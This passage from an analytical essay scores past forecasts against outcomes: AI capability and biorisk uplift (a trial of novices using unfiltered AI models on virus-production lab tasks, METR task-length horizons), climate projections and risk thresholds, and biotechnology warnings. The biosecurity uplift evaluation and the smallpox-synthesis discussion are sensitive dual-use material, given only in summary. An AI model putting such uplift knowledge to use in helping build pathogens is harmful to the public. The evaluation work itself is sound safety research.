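Parry and colleagues mainly wanted forecasts of the results of a laboratory trial then under way. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the models' usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants worked on their own on tasks that together model how somebody might build a virus from its genetic sequence. The main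 measure was how many completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, as did five of the 76 without it. Four successes in 77 would be unlikely if the true success rate were much above 13%, so the forecast of 27% was clearly too high. The superforecasters came closest, as they had on climate technology, and both times they expected the least to happen.

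It is less clear that forecasters overestimated the help that AI gives. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. With so few successes, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI raises success on a typical task 1.4 times, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The overall forecast implied a ratio of about 2.3, which lies inside that interval. The virologists were furthest out on how many novices would succeed, yet their implied ratio of 1.3 is the closest of the three to the pooled estimate. (A ratio of two medians is a rough measure, and there were only 17 virologists.)

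There were also signs of partial progress. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. But for assembling DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Hong and colleagues suggest why o3 could match virologists on a written test while its users struggled in the lab. Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask, or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. Watching somebody handle cells may also teach more than reading about it. Epoch AI cites a study in which forecasters were "drastically underestimating uplift". If that means the virology test, Epoch AI appears to confuse what a model knows, which the test measured, with how much it helps users. Epoch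 AI also thinks that GPT-5.2 now gives non-experts meaningful help. That model is newer than those in the trial, so this view and the trial's result could both be right.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Their participants had only four hours' training in using AI, and better models have since replaced the ones they used. However, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

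Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues showed 65 of the forecasters the result. Their median estimate of outbreak risk in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. For a repeat of the trial in 2026, the median forecast of the success rate for people with AI was 7%, with the middle half of forecasts between 6% and 7.5%. That is striking agreement, given that one participant more or less changes the success rate by 1.3 points. After overestimating badly, the forecasters seem to have anchored on the latest result, which came from four people. For 2030 they expected 11%.

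### A solved problem and an open question

Official criteria can keep a forecasting question open long after the event has happened. In 2025 LEAP, the panel whose dates for AGI appeared in the previous section, estimated the probability that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven mathematical problems in 2000. The median expert gave a probability of 20.4% for 2030 and the median superforecaster 20.5%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

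AI solved one of the problems the following year. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had proved in 88 hours that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that part of the fluid moves infinitely fast. Another model then put the proof into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports.

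LEAP's question is still open because it counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. If the proof is published in 2027, the institute could recognise it in 2029 at the earliest, in time for the 2030 deadline. But the institute took seven years to recognise the only earlier solution, to the Poincaré conjecture. A similar delay would push recognition of this proof to about 2034, and the 2030 question would resolve as "no".

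The superforecaster Dan Mayland noticed the two-year rule and gave only a 2% probability for 2027. His forecast will almost certainly receive an excellent Brier score. But it would have badly misled anyone who read it as a label for the capability, because AI solved the problem more than a year before the deadline.

The medians of about 20% have a similar ambiguity. A forecast of recognition by 2030 combines two estimates:

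$$P(\text{recognised by 2030}) = P(\text{solved early enough}) \times P(\text{recognised in time} \mid \text{solved early enough})$$

The panelists' 20% implies a 40% chance of an early enough solution if they gave the institute a 50% chance of acting in time, and a 22% chance if they gave it 90%. Mayland, who gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, suspected that the question's detailed conditions had lowered the other panelists' forecasts. The published medians are not enough to tell how surprised the panel should be.

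Five specialists must also be willing to agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and "likely could not have been produced without the AI". The agents relied heavily on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, and the remaining step was to make it work with a smooth outside force. The specialists will probably accept AI's role, since it supplied the whole proof, but one could argue that people would have found the proof before long.

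Mayland's higher forecast rested largely on a remark by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who said at the start of 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. A different company did so about 20 months later. Mayland had reasonably wondered whether the remark was hype. It was a better guide than the panel's median, but a single memorable success is weak evidence about developers' predicted dates in general.

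### Forecasting the length of tasks

The evaluation group METR has a measure of AI ability that many forecasters now use. METR calls it a "time horizon", but it refers to the length of a task and not to a date, so "task-length horizon" is clearer here. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, evaluators time skilled people on a collection of software, machine-learning and cyber-security tasks. They then run an AI model on the same tasks and fit a curve for how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The curve can be written as

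$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls off. Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives $t = h/4^{1/\beta}$. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported METR's figures for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio of about 5.5 implies a $\beta$ of roughly 0.8. A demand for reliability therefore shortens the measured horizon a great deal.

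In April and May 2026, LEAP's panelists forecast when a model would manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. They also forecast the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of 2026, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase expected by the end of the year had therefore happened within three weeks of the survey opening.

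The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months, and at that pace the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. For it to reach eight hours only in 2030, the doubling time would have to lengthen to two and a half years or more from January 2027. There could be reasons for such a slowdown, but it seems more likely that many panelists gave the 2030 date without working out what their 2026 figure implied. The superforecasters' answer of 2028 is close to the date implied by their 2026 figure.

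METR's latest update suggests an even earlier date. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that task-length horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours at 50% success on a new, harder set of tasks. If the 50% horizon is still 5.5 times the 80% horizon, as it was for GPT-5, that corresponds to about five hours at 80%, which is above all three forecasts for the end of 2026 but short of eight hours. At the current pace, models would reach eight hours in early 2027. The estimate is February 2027 if we start instead from Mythos's 3 hours 6 minutes in May and use the slower long-run doubling time of about seven months. The experts' label looks about three years too long, and the superforecasters' about one year too long.

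Both calculations assume that the measure is sound. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the time horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. That is about 1.2 doublings, which would shift the eight-hour date by four months at the recent pace or eight months at the older one. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. This casts some doubt on the speed of earlier progress, but less on a forecast from three hours to eight, because Fithian found that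 difficulty rises fairly steadily outside that range.

Forecasts of faster progress also have a mixed record. ryan_greenblatt (2025) reports in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* having thought it plausible that models would complete eight-hour tasks with 50% success by August 2025. GPT-5 reached little more than a quarter of that length. A commenter on tdo's post pointed out that a curve in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, reached four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025. Mythos was still short of four hours in May 2026.

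In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the 50% horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of about 15 to 40 hours. Within weeks METR measured about 12 hours for a new model. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published on Planned Obsolescence in March, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would instead be over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

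METR's November estimate of 27 hours is close to the January forecast and far below the revised one. The comparison is loose, since the new tasks are harder, public models may lag behind unreleased ones, and the year has a few weeks left. Still, the original forecast did little more than extend the long-run trend, and Cotra abandoned it because of a measurement whose 95% interval, 5 to 66 hours, was wide enough to fit almost any forecast for the year.

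### From capabilities to effects

The claim that AI labels run too long fits most of these capability forecasts. Forecasts from the tournament, on the virology test and on LEAP's question about eight-hour tasks were all too late, by anything from a year to five or more. The exceptions come mainly from people who already expected very fast progress, which suggests that the error varies by group of forecasters. There is no good case for shortening every AI label by a fixed amount regardless of who issued it.

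The evidence on real-world effects is more limited and mixed. Public concern rose more slowly than the AI Digest's respondents expected, and novices in the laboratory did worse than forecasters expected, but revenue far exceeded expectations. Revenue may have come so much sooner because a company can sell access to a better model on the day it is ready, whereas a novice has to learn to use the model and then carry out the work by hand.

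Other evidence from 2026 fits the idea that usefulness lags behind test scores. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

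In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap by comparing estimates of METR's measure with figures from OpenAI and Google on the work that AI completes inside those companies. At 80% success, the METR-style estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the recent pace, if AI improves as fast at messy work as at tidy tasks. Naam argues that it improves more slowly at messy work, in which case the lag is longer and growing. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because the METR-style estimates come from a general index of AI ability and the internal figures come from two companies' records of their own work.

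This kind of lag matters for risk labels because they usually concern harm. None of the decided AI questions here was about when AI would first contribute to a mass-casualty attack or other large-scale harm. Forecasters may learn from these questions to expect capabilities early, but they can't learn how long harm will take to follow. The wait could be short if an attacker can use the capability at once, as a company selling a model can.

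One of LEAP's pending questions is about the adoption of driverless vehicles, which provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. Mayland assumed that the share would double every year, partly because operators face a new set of regulations in each city, and forecast 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert forecast 7.3% for 2027, which requires the share to triple every year.

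## Climate projections and risk thresholds against what was observed

Forecasts about driverless cars depend on the technology and on what companies and regulators do. Climate projections also combine physics with human behaviour, but climate scientists can score the two separately. They have published dated projections since 1970, so the oldest can be compared with decades of observations.

### Seventeen projections of global warming

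Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared past projections of the global average temperature with what happened after publication. For the years up to the early 1990s, they searched for every paper that projected both temperature and carbon dioxide levels. They then added projections from the early reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate panel. The main comparison covers 17 projections published from 1970 to 2001. (They left out one from 2007 because ten years of temperatures are too noisy to say much.)

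A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Ten of the 17 passed. Of the other seven, four projected too much warming and three too little.

Some of those errors came mostly from wrong guesses about future emissions rather than from the models' physics. A climate model calculates how temperature responds to "forcing", the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, measured in watts per square metre. To project the temperature for a given year, modellers also have to guess how much people will emit, and even a perfect model will give the wrong temperature if that guess is wrong. Hausfather and colleagues removed this source of error.

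1. For each projection, they worked out how fast its authors had expected forcing from human activity to grow.
2. They fitted a line to the projected temperatures and forcings, which gives the degrees of warming per unit of forcing.
3. They multiplied this by 3.7, the forcing that a doubling of carbon dioxide produces.
4. They did the same for the real world, combining five temperature records with 1,000 estimates of actual forcing.
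5. They compared the two results.

As a formula, with $\Delta T$ for the change in temperature and $\Delta F$ for the change in forcing, the quantity they compared is

$$\text{implied transient climate response} = 3.7 \times \frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}$$

In 1988, James Hansen and colleagues published three warming scenarios, which featured in testimony to the US Congress that year. They called Scenario B perhaps the most plausible. It projected about 54% more warming than occurred, but its forcing also grew 27% faster than actual forcing. The model therefore overestimated the warming per unit of forcing by only about 21% (1.54/1.27 ≈ 1.21). Part of this remaining error arises because the models report air temperatures everywhere, while the observations use water temperatures at sea, which lowers the measured trend by about 7%. Allowing for that leaves an error of about 13%. Even the 21% difference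 is within the uncertainty, so Scenario B is consistent with observations on this measure.

After the correction, 14 of the 17 projections passed. Five had moved from fail to pass, and one, by J. Murray Mitchell in 1970, had moved from pass to fail. Mitchell's temperature projection was very accurate because two errors cancelled out. The model left out the time that oceans take to absorb heat, which made it too sensitive, and every forcing except carbon dioxide, which made the total forcing too low.

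The rise from 10 to 14 overstates how much the correction helped. Hausfather and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 both before and after the correction, equivalent to missing the observed rate of warming by roughly 30%. The five projections that moved from fail to pass all scored higher afterwards, but four of the models from the 1970s scored lower. Uncertainty about the actual forcing probably also made the corrected test easier to pass.

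The correction works poorly when forcing changes abruptly. In Hansen's Scenario C, forcing stops growing after 2000, but the oceans are still warming in response to earlier forcing, so the model appears too sensitive. Gavin Schmidt acknowledges this limit in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019). Schmidt, one of Hausfather's co-authors, works at the NASA institute that produced Hansen's model, so the review was not fully independent, though the team published its data and code.

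In the comments under Schmidt's article, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr objected that Hansen's forecasts "ran hot", as had the IPCC's in 1990. He did not blame Hansen for failing to foresee emissions but thought the projected temperatures should still be tested. He and Schmidt are largely answering different questions. The relevant result is 14 out of 17 if the label is conditional (this much warming for this much forcing) and 10 out of 17 if it is a date. At the observed rate, the warming that Scenario B projected for the first 20 years would take about 31 years.

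The excess forcing in Scenario B came mainly from methane and halocarbons, a group of industrial gases that includes CFCs. Another commenter pointed out that the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, had limited CFC emissions. Some of the warming that did not occur may therefore have been prevented. Actions by governments and companies are hard to forecast and can also be overestimated, as green hydrogen and carbon capture were in the tournament.

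### Sea level and two errors that cancelled

The early sea-level projections also look accurate at first. In 1996 the IPCC projected a most likely rise of almost 8 cm over the next 30 years, and the actual rise was 9 cm, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, which describes research by Torbjörn Törnqvist, Sönke Dangendorf and colleagues.

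But the IPCC had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm. Since the total was only about 1 cm short, the IPCC must have overestimated the other contributions, such as the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of glaciers, by about 1 cm. Scientists in the mid-1990s knew little about how warm ocean water could destabilise parts of the Antarctic ice sheet from below. Ice from Greenland also flowed into the sea faster than they had foreseen.

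"Spot on" is a fair description of the total over 30 years, but the errors may not cancel over a century. *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions*, a chapter of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, reports that Greenland lost ice more than seven times as fast in 2010–2016 as in 1992–1999, and Antarctica four times as fast. A projection that underestimates a component accelerating like this will fall further behind observations. The match so far also does little to narrow the IPCC's 1996 range for 2100, which was 13 to 94 cm according to *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections* (2018).

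Other checks of sea-level projections are mostly favourable. The central estimate in the IPCC's 2001 report was too low at first, at less than 2 mm a year compared with a measured rate of 3.3 mm for 1993–2006. *Evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6* reports that the IPCC's 2013 projections were highly consistent with the observed change from 2007 to 2018. After filtering out most natural variability, Camargo found in *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* that regional projections agreed with observations over 96% of the ocean's area.

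### How experts colour a burning ember

A level of risk is harder to check than a temperature or a sea level, which instruments can measure. The IPCC usually makes its risk labels conditional on the amount of warming. Its best-known display of these labels is the "burning embers" diagram, in which each bar represents one kind of risk and changes colour as the temperature rises. White means no detectable impact, yellow means moderate risk, red means high risk and purple, which the IPCC added in 2014, means very high risk.

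The original 2001 diagram had five bars. One covered "large-scale singular events", which are abrupt or irreversible changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet or the loss of the Amazon forest. The others covered threatened ecosystems and communities, extreme weather, the uneven distribution of harm, and total global damage.

Experts decide where the colours change, and their methods have become more formal. *Burning Embers*, by Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, reports that the 2001 authors reached a consensus in meetings without systematically documenting the process. For a 2019 report on land, eight authors first collected evidence from more than 300 articles and agreed on what each risk level meant. They then estimated the temperature at each colour change, with lower and upper bounds, in two anonymous Delphi-style rounds, and discussed each change with a facilitator until they agreed.

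More than 110 authors contributed to the embers in the Sixth Assessment Report, published in 2022. The Met Office's *Reasons for concern* describes how they judged the risk of losing the Amazon forest. Tree deaths and large fires had already increased, though partly because of land clearance, so the authors put the start of moderate risk at about 1°C of warming. Models projected further drying and more burning as temperatures rose, and they put high risk at 2°C, with a range of 1.5 to 3°C. They combined this with similar evidence about ice sheets and coral reefs to colour the bar for the whole category.

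### From 5.5°C to 2°C

The estimated temperature at which the risk of large-scale singular events becomes high has fallen a long way since 2001. The figures below are relative to pre-industrial temperatures and come from Zommers and colleagues and the IPCC's 2022 chapter.

| IPCC report | Warming at which risk turns from moderate to high |
|---|---|
| Third Assessment, 2001 | about 5.5°C |
| Fifth Assessment, 2014 | 1.6–3.6°C |
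| Special report on 1.5°C, 2018 | below 2°C, with the upper end of the range at 2.5°C |
| Sixth Assessment, 2022 | 1.5–2.5°C, with a median of 2.0°C |

(The Fourth Assessment, in 2007, updated its judgements in words and had no new diagram of the five categories. Some of its authors published one in a journal two years later.)

Most of the fall had happened by 2014, and this threshold hardly moved between 2018 and 2022. The threshold for very high risk, however, dropped from above 5°C to between 2.5 and 4°C.

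Turning these thresholds into dates requires a forecast of warming. TerraDaily puts current warming at 1.2°C, averaged over 20 years, and reports that the world is on track for 2.7°C by the end of the century. A straight line between those figures reaches 2°C in about 2065 and is still far below 5.5°C in 2100. On this forecast, ice-sheet collapse would be a risk for the next century or later under the 2001 threshold, but a high risk within about 40 years under the 2022 threshold.

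The IPCC based this part of its "high risk at 2°C" judgement mainly on how much sea-level rise each level of warming would cause over the next 2,000 years, rather than the next 100 to 200. It put that rise at 2 to 6 metres if warming peaks at 2°C. The rating therefore does not mean that the ice sheets will collapse when warming reaches 2°C. The threshold is closer to a deadline for preventing the harm than to a date for its arrival. The diagram also assumes low to no adaptation (IPCC, 2025), so better coastal defences could reduce the eventual damage.

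### Evidence or method

According to the Met Office, all five risk categories reach high or very high risk at lower temperatures in the 2022 assessment than in the 2014 one. The average threshold for high risk across the categories had already fallen from 2.85 to 1.5°C between the 2001 and 2007 assessments, according to a study that Zommers and colleagues cite.

Zommers and colleagues attribute most of the shift to new evidence, and they cite specific findings for singular events. The main reason for the change in 2014 was evidence that ice sheets had shrunk substantially during the last interglacial, a warm period more than 100,000 years ago, when the world was no more than 2°C warmer than before industrialisation. By 2018 there were also signs that part of the West Antarctic ice sheet might have begun an unstoppable retreat. In *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental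 Panel on Climate Change*, Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues (2025) rule out revised estimates of past warming as an explanation. Those estimates changed by 0.08°C between the 2014 and 2022 reports, but several thresholds moved by roughly 1°C.

Changes in method may still have played some part. Only two of the 19 people who wrote the relevant chapter in 2007 had worked on its 2001 predecessor, so a largely new group may have judged the same evidence differently. The definitions of the colours also changed. In 2022 the IPCC described its methods as "identical" to those of 2014 but "enhanced by a structured approach", so the added structure may have had some effect. Zommers and colleagues, several of whom had helped to make the diagrams, say that a full analysis of the causes is beyond the scope of their review.

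However, a general drift towards alarm would not explain why some thresholds rose or did not change. The thresholds for threatened ecosystems and for the distribution of harm were fairly stable across several reports. The 2014 report put some risks from extreme weather at slightly higher temperatures than before, probably in part because the assessment had begun to require evidence that climate change had caused the impacts. New evidence seems to be the right explanation for singular events, where the shift is largest and the findings are easiest to name. A stronger test would be to have a new panel apply the 2022 procedure to the literature available in 2001.

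Like repeated surveys, this shows that better-informed experts changed their minds. It doesn't prove that the 2001 label was wrong, since the world has not yet warmed by 2°C. The threshold for moderate risk is easier to check because the world has already passed it. In 2014 the IPCC put it between 0.6 and 1.6°C. The IPCC later narrowed the range to 0.7–1.0°C because mass coral bleaching had become apparent at about 0.7°C, in the 1990s, and signs of damage in the Amazon at about 1°C. The 2014 range held up, with the risk appearing towards its lower end.

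### The ice-free Arctic summers that did not come

Some well-known climate warnings were wrong in the opposite direction, predicting change too early. In December 2007, after a record summer melt, the oceanographer Wieslaw Maslowski projected that the Arctic Ocean could lose its summer ice by 2013, and suggested even this might be too conservative. In a 2012 paper, Maslowski and colleagues extrapolated the recent loss of ice volume and arrived at 2016, give or take three years. Also in 2012, the Cambridge physicist Peter Wadhams predicted a final collapse of the summer ice by 2015 or 2016.

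Scientists usually call the Arctic Ocean ice-free when less than 1 million square kilometres of ice remain. The lowest extent of the 2010s, in September 2012, was about 3.4 million, so all three dates were too early. The predicted ice loss is better described as late than as a false alarm, because the IPCC still expects at least one practically ice-free September before 2050.

The forecasters had some reason to distrust the models. From 1953 to 2006 the ice shrank about three times as fast as the models in the IPCC's 2007 report simulated on average. But the forecasters instead extrapolated a steep trend from a decade of ice data, which was too little to show that the trend would continue. The trend ended near a record low, so natural variability could easily be mistaken for acceleration. Thin ice also grows back quickly in winter, which slows the decline.

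The warnings also became more precise as they spread. In December 2009 former US vice-president Al Gore cited Maslowski's work for a 75% chance that the Arctic would be ice-free for part of the summer within five to seven years. Maslowski replied that he would never estimate the likelihood so exactly. The forecast failed, giving it a Brier score of 0.56, which is worse than the 0.25 a forecast of 50% would have scored. It would be unfair to attribute that score to Maslowski, or to climate scientists in general, since the IPCC never endorsed these dates.

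### Do climate scientists lean towards caution?

In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to underestimate changes rather than exaggerate them. They called this "erring on the side of least drama" and attributed it to professional norms such as restraint, objectivity and scepticism. Scientists who follow these norms may demand stronger evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a reassuring one.

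*A simple climate change model for the concerned public* similarly argues that the IPCC tends to leave out high-end estimates because it depends on wide agreement, that underestimating harms a scientist's reputation less than exaggerating, and that governments lobby the panel. *Climate Endgame* adds that none of the IPCC's fourteen special reports covered extreme or catastrophic climate change.

In 1996, the IPCC underestimated how much the ice sheets would contribute to sea-level rise. Its models also underestimated the loss of Arctic sea ice, and it has lowered its temperature threshold for singular events by several degrees. According to a recent study described in ICCI's *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026), ice-sheet models still cannot adequately represent some processes and may underestimate future sea-level rise.

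Temperature projections are the main evidence against a general bias. Hausfather and colleagues found no systematic tendency to overestimate or underestimate warming, and the IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected too much warming, largely because it assumed forcing would grow 55% faster than it did. If professional restraint affected every forecast, it should have lowered these projections too. Camargo also found that regional projections tended to overestimate the part of sea-level change that comes from added water, including water from melting land ice.

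The IPCC has also sometimes presented dramatic possibilities openly. Clase describes a study by researchers who had access to all four lead-author meetings for the Sixth Assessment Report. That report's summary for policymakers included a low-likelihood, worst-case curve for sea-level rise next to high-confidence projections. The panel also co-sponsored a workshop on tipping points in November 2025, according to IPCC's *Progress Report WGI* (2026).

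A narrower explanation that fits this mixture better is that scientists tend to leave a process out of a projection when they can't yet model it. In climate science, many of the missing processes speed up the loss of ice. The IPCC's main sea-level range in 2007, for instance, left out future rapid changes in ice flow. Projections with such gaps would underestimate ice loss but have little bias for average temperature, which is roughly what happened. Brysse and colleagues could reply that leaving out a poorly understood danger is itself a cautious choice, and they would have a point. But experts should raise their estimates across the board only if the problem is restraint. If it is missing processes, they should look for what a particular estimate omits.

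### Why average warming was easier to date

Average warming responds almost proportionally to forcing, so an error in the forcing or the physics produces a similar percentage error in the projected warming. If a projection puts some level of warming 30 years away and is wrong by the typical 30%, that level arrives about nine years early or late. Greenhouse gases have had a much larger effect than natural variation over the past 50 years. George Tselioudis wrote in a comment under Schmidt's article that this is why even the models of the 1970s, which had no real ocean circulation, could capture the trend.

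Abrupt changes depend on thresholds, and a small error in a threshold can shift the date by decades. If the temperature rises by $r$ degrees a year and the threshold is uncertain by $\Delta T$ degrees, the date is uncertain by

$$\Delta t = \frac{\Delta T}{r}$$

If warming rises in a straight line from 1.2°C now to 2.7°C in 2100, $r$ is 0.02°C a year. At that rate, the IPCC's range of 1.5 to 2.5°C for high risk covers 50 years, from about 2040 to 2090, even if the warming forecast is perfect. The fall from 5.5°C to 2°C since 2001 equals 175 years of warming at that rate.

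Global average temperature may also be a poor guide to the local conditions that matter. The stability of the West Antarctic ice sheet depends on the temperature of the water in cavities beneath its floating edges, and the IPCC calls the link between this water temperature and global temperature "indirect and ambiguous". Scientists cannot yet tell whether the observed retreat would continue by itself, would stop if warming stopped, or reflects a temporary natural change in the currents.

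The best evidence for the thresholds is also little help in judging how fast the ice sheets would melt. During the last interglacial, the world was about 0.5 to 1.5°C warmer than before industrialisation, and sea level was probably 5 to 10 metres higher. This supports the argument by Chris Stokes and colleagues, reported by TerraDaily, that today's warming is already enough to raise sea level several metres over the coming centuries. But that warm period lasted about 13,000 years, according to *Already Too Warm for the Ice Sheets* (2025), so this evidence cannot show whether the ice took centuries or millennia to melt.

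The choice of which processes to include matters more for projections further into the future. With very high emissions, the IPCC projects a sea-level rise of roughly 2 to 7 metres by 2300. If tall ice cliffs in Antarctica begin to collapse under their own weight, which is possible but poorly understood, the range becomes 9.5 to 16.2 metres. Kopp and colleagues class some of this uncertainty as unquantifiable, so a planner cannot simply average the two ranges to get a best estimate. The problem is smaller for the coming decades. According to the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), extending tide-gauge trends to 2050 supports the middle of the IPCC's current projections.

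## Biotechnology: what was warned of and what came

Hausfather and colleagues could correct old climate projections for wrong guesses about emissions. Nobody can make a similar correction to warnings about biotechnology, because so much depends on what a few people choose to do. The evidence comes from famous individual cases, which may not be typical.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to hold off on some of these experiments, such as putting DNA from tumour viruses into bacteria. The usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and the committee feared that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread disease.

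About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and host bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and the group advised against a few experiments altogether. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines along these lines in 1976.

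The Asilomar group gave the harm a conditional label instead of a date. They thought an accident might happen at any time if researchers worked without containment. They also admitted that their first estimates of risk would be largely intuitive and would need revising. The National Institutes of Health soon relaxed the rules, in 1979 and again in the early 1980s, after which most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions.

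The capability existed before the meeting, but no harmful incident of the kind people feared is known to have followed. It is easier here than in most cases to judge whether the hazard was a false alarm or was prevented. Researchers tested the mechanism by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli*, and found the bacteria far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. After the rules were relaxed, laboratories did vastly more experiments under weaker precautions, which allowed a comparison with and without the safeguard. Berg wrote in 2008 that, as far as anyone knew, none of these experiments had been a hazard to public health.

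"False alarm" therefore fits ordinary gene splicing better than "prevented". We can infer little from this about experiments on dangerous pathogens, which remained under strict containment, and nothing about deliberate misuse, because the organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda.

### Viruses made from synthetic DNA

In 2002 researchers in New York State announced that they had made infectious poliovirus from chemically synthesised DNA. In 2017 it was reported that a Canadian team had done the same with horsepox, a relative of smallpox. People worried that somebody could recreate smallpox, which the World Health Organization (WHO) had declared eradicated in 1980.

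A group advising the WHO had concluded in 2015 that, because of DNA synthesis, nobody could ever rule out the return of smallpox. The conclusion concerned capability and gave no date, and the horsepox result supported it within two years. The two milestones are only the latest possible dates for the capability. They mark when a team with the money and a reason to do the work made it public, and others might have been able to do it earlier.

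No outbreak or attack is known to have involved a synthesised virus, so the risk is still at the first stage of arrival. Prevention may be part of the reason, since many companies that sell DNA check orders for dangerous sequences. Another reason may be that few people have both the skill and the wish to cause such harm.

### Gene-edited babies

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that any resulting child can pass the change on. In April 2015 Chinese researchers reported editing human embryos that could not have developed into babies. That December the science academies of the US, UK and China held a summit in Washington. Its chair, the biologist David Baltimore, opened it by saying that scientists sensed they were close to being able to alter human heredity. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to use the technique to create a child until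 safety questions were resolved and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate.

Neither condition had been met when the scientist He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed, and a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

The summit's organisers had said when heritable editing *should* happen, not when it *would*, so it would be unfair to score their conclusion as a failed forecast. Agreement among thousands of scientists is also a poor guide to when something that one team can do alone will happen. Baltimore's "close" was a vague horizon label, but it held up well, as did the under-5-year band in the 2017 bioengineering scan.

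The births were the first use of the capability, and arguably the first harmful incident, because He Jiankui exposed healthy embryos to unnecessary risk. It is not publicly known whether the children's health has suffered. Nothing on a large scale has followed.

### Does a quiet decade refute a 33% forecast?

The next three warnings concerned mass harm and came with deadlines. For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005), US senator Richard Lugar sent questionnaires to 132 security experts and received 85 replies. He asked the experts for the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" within five years and within ten.

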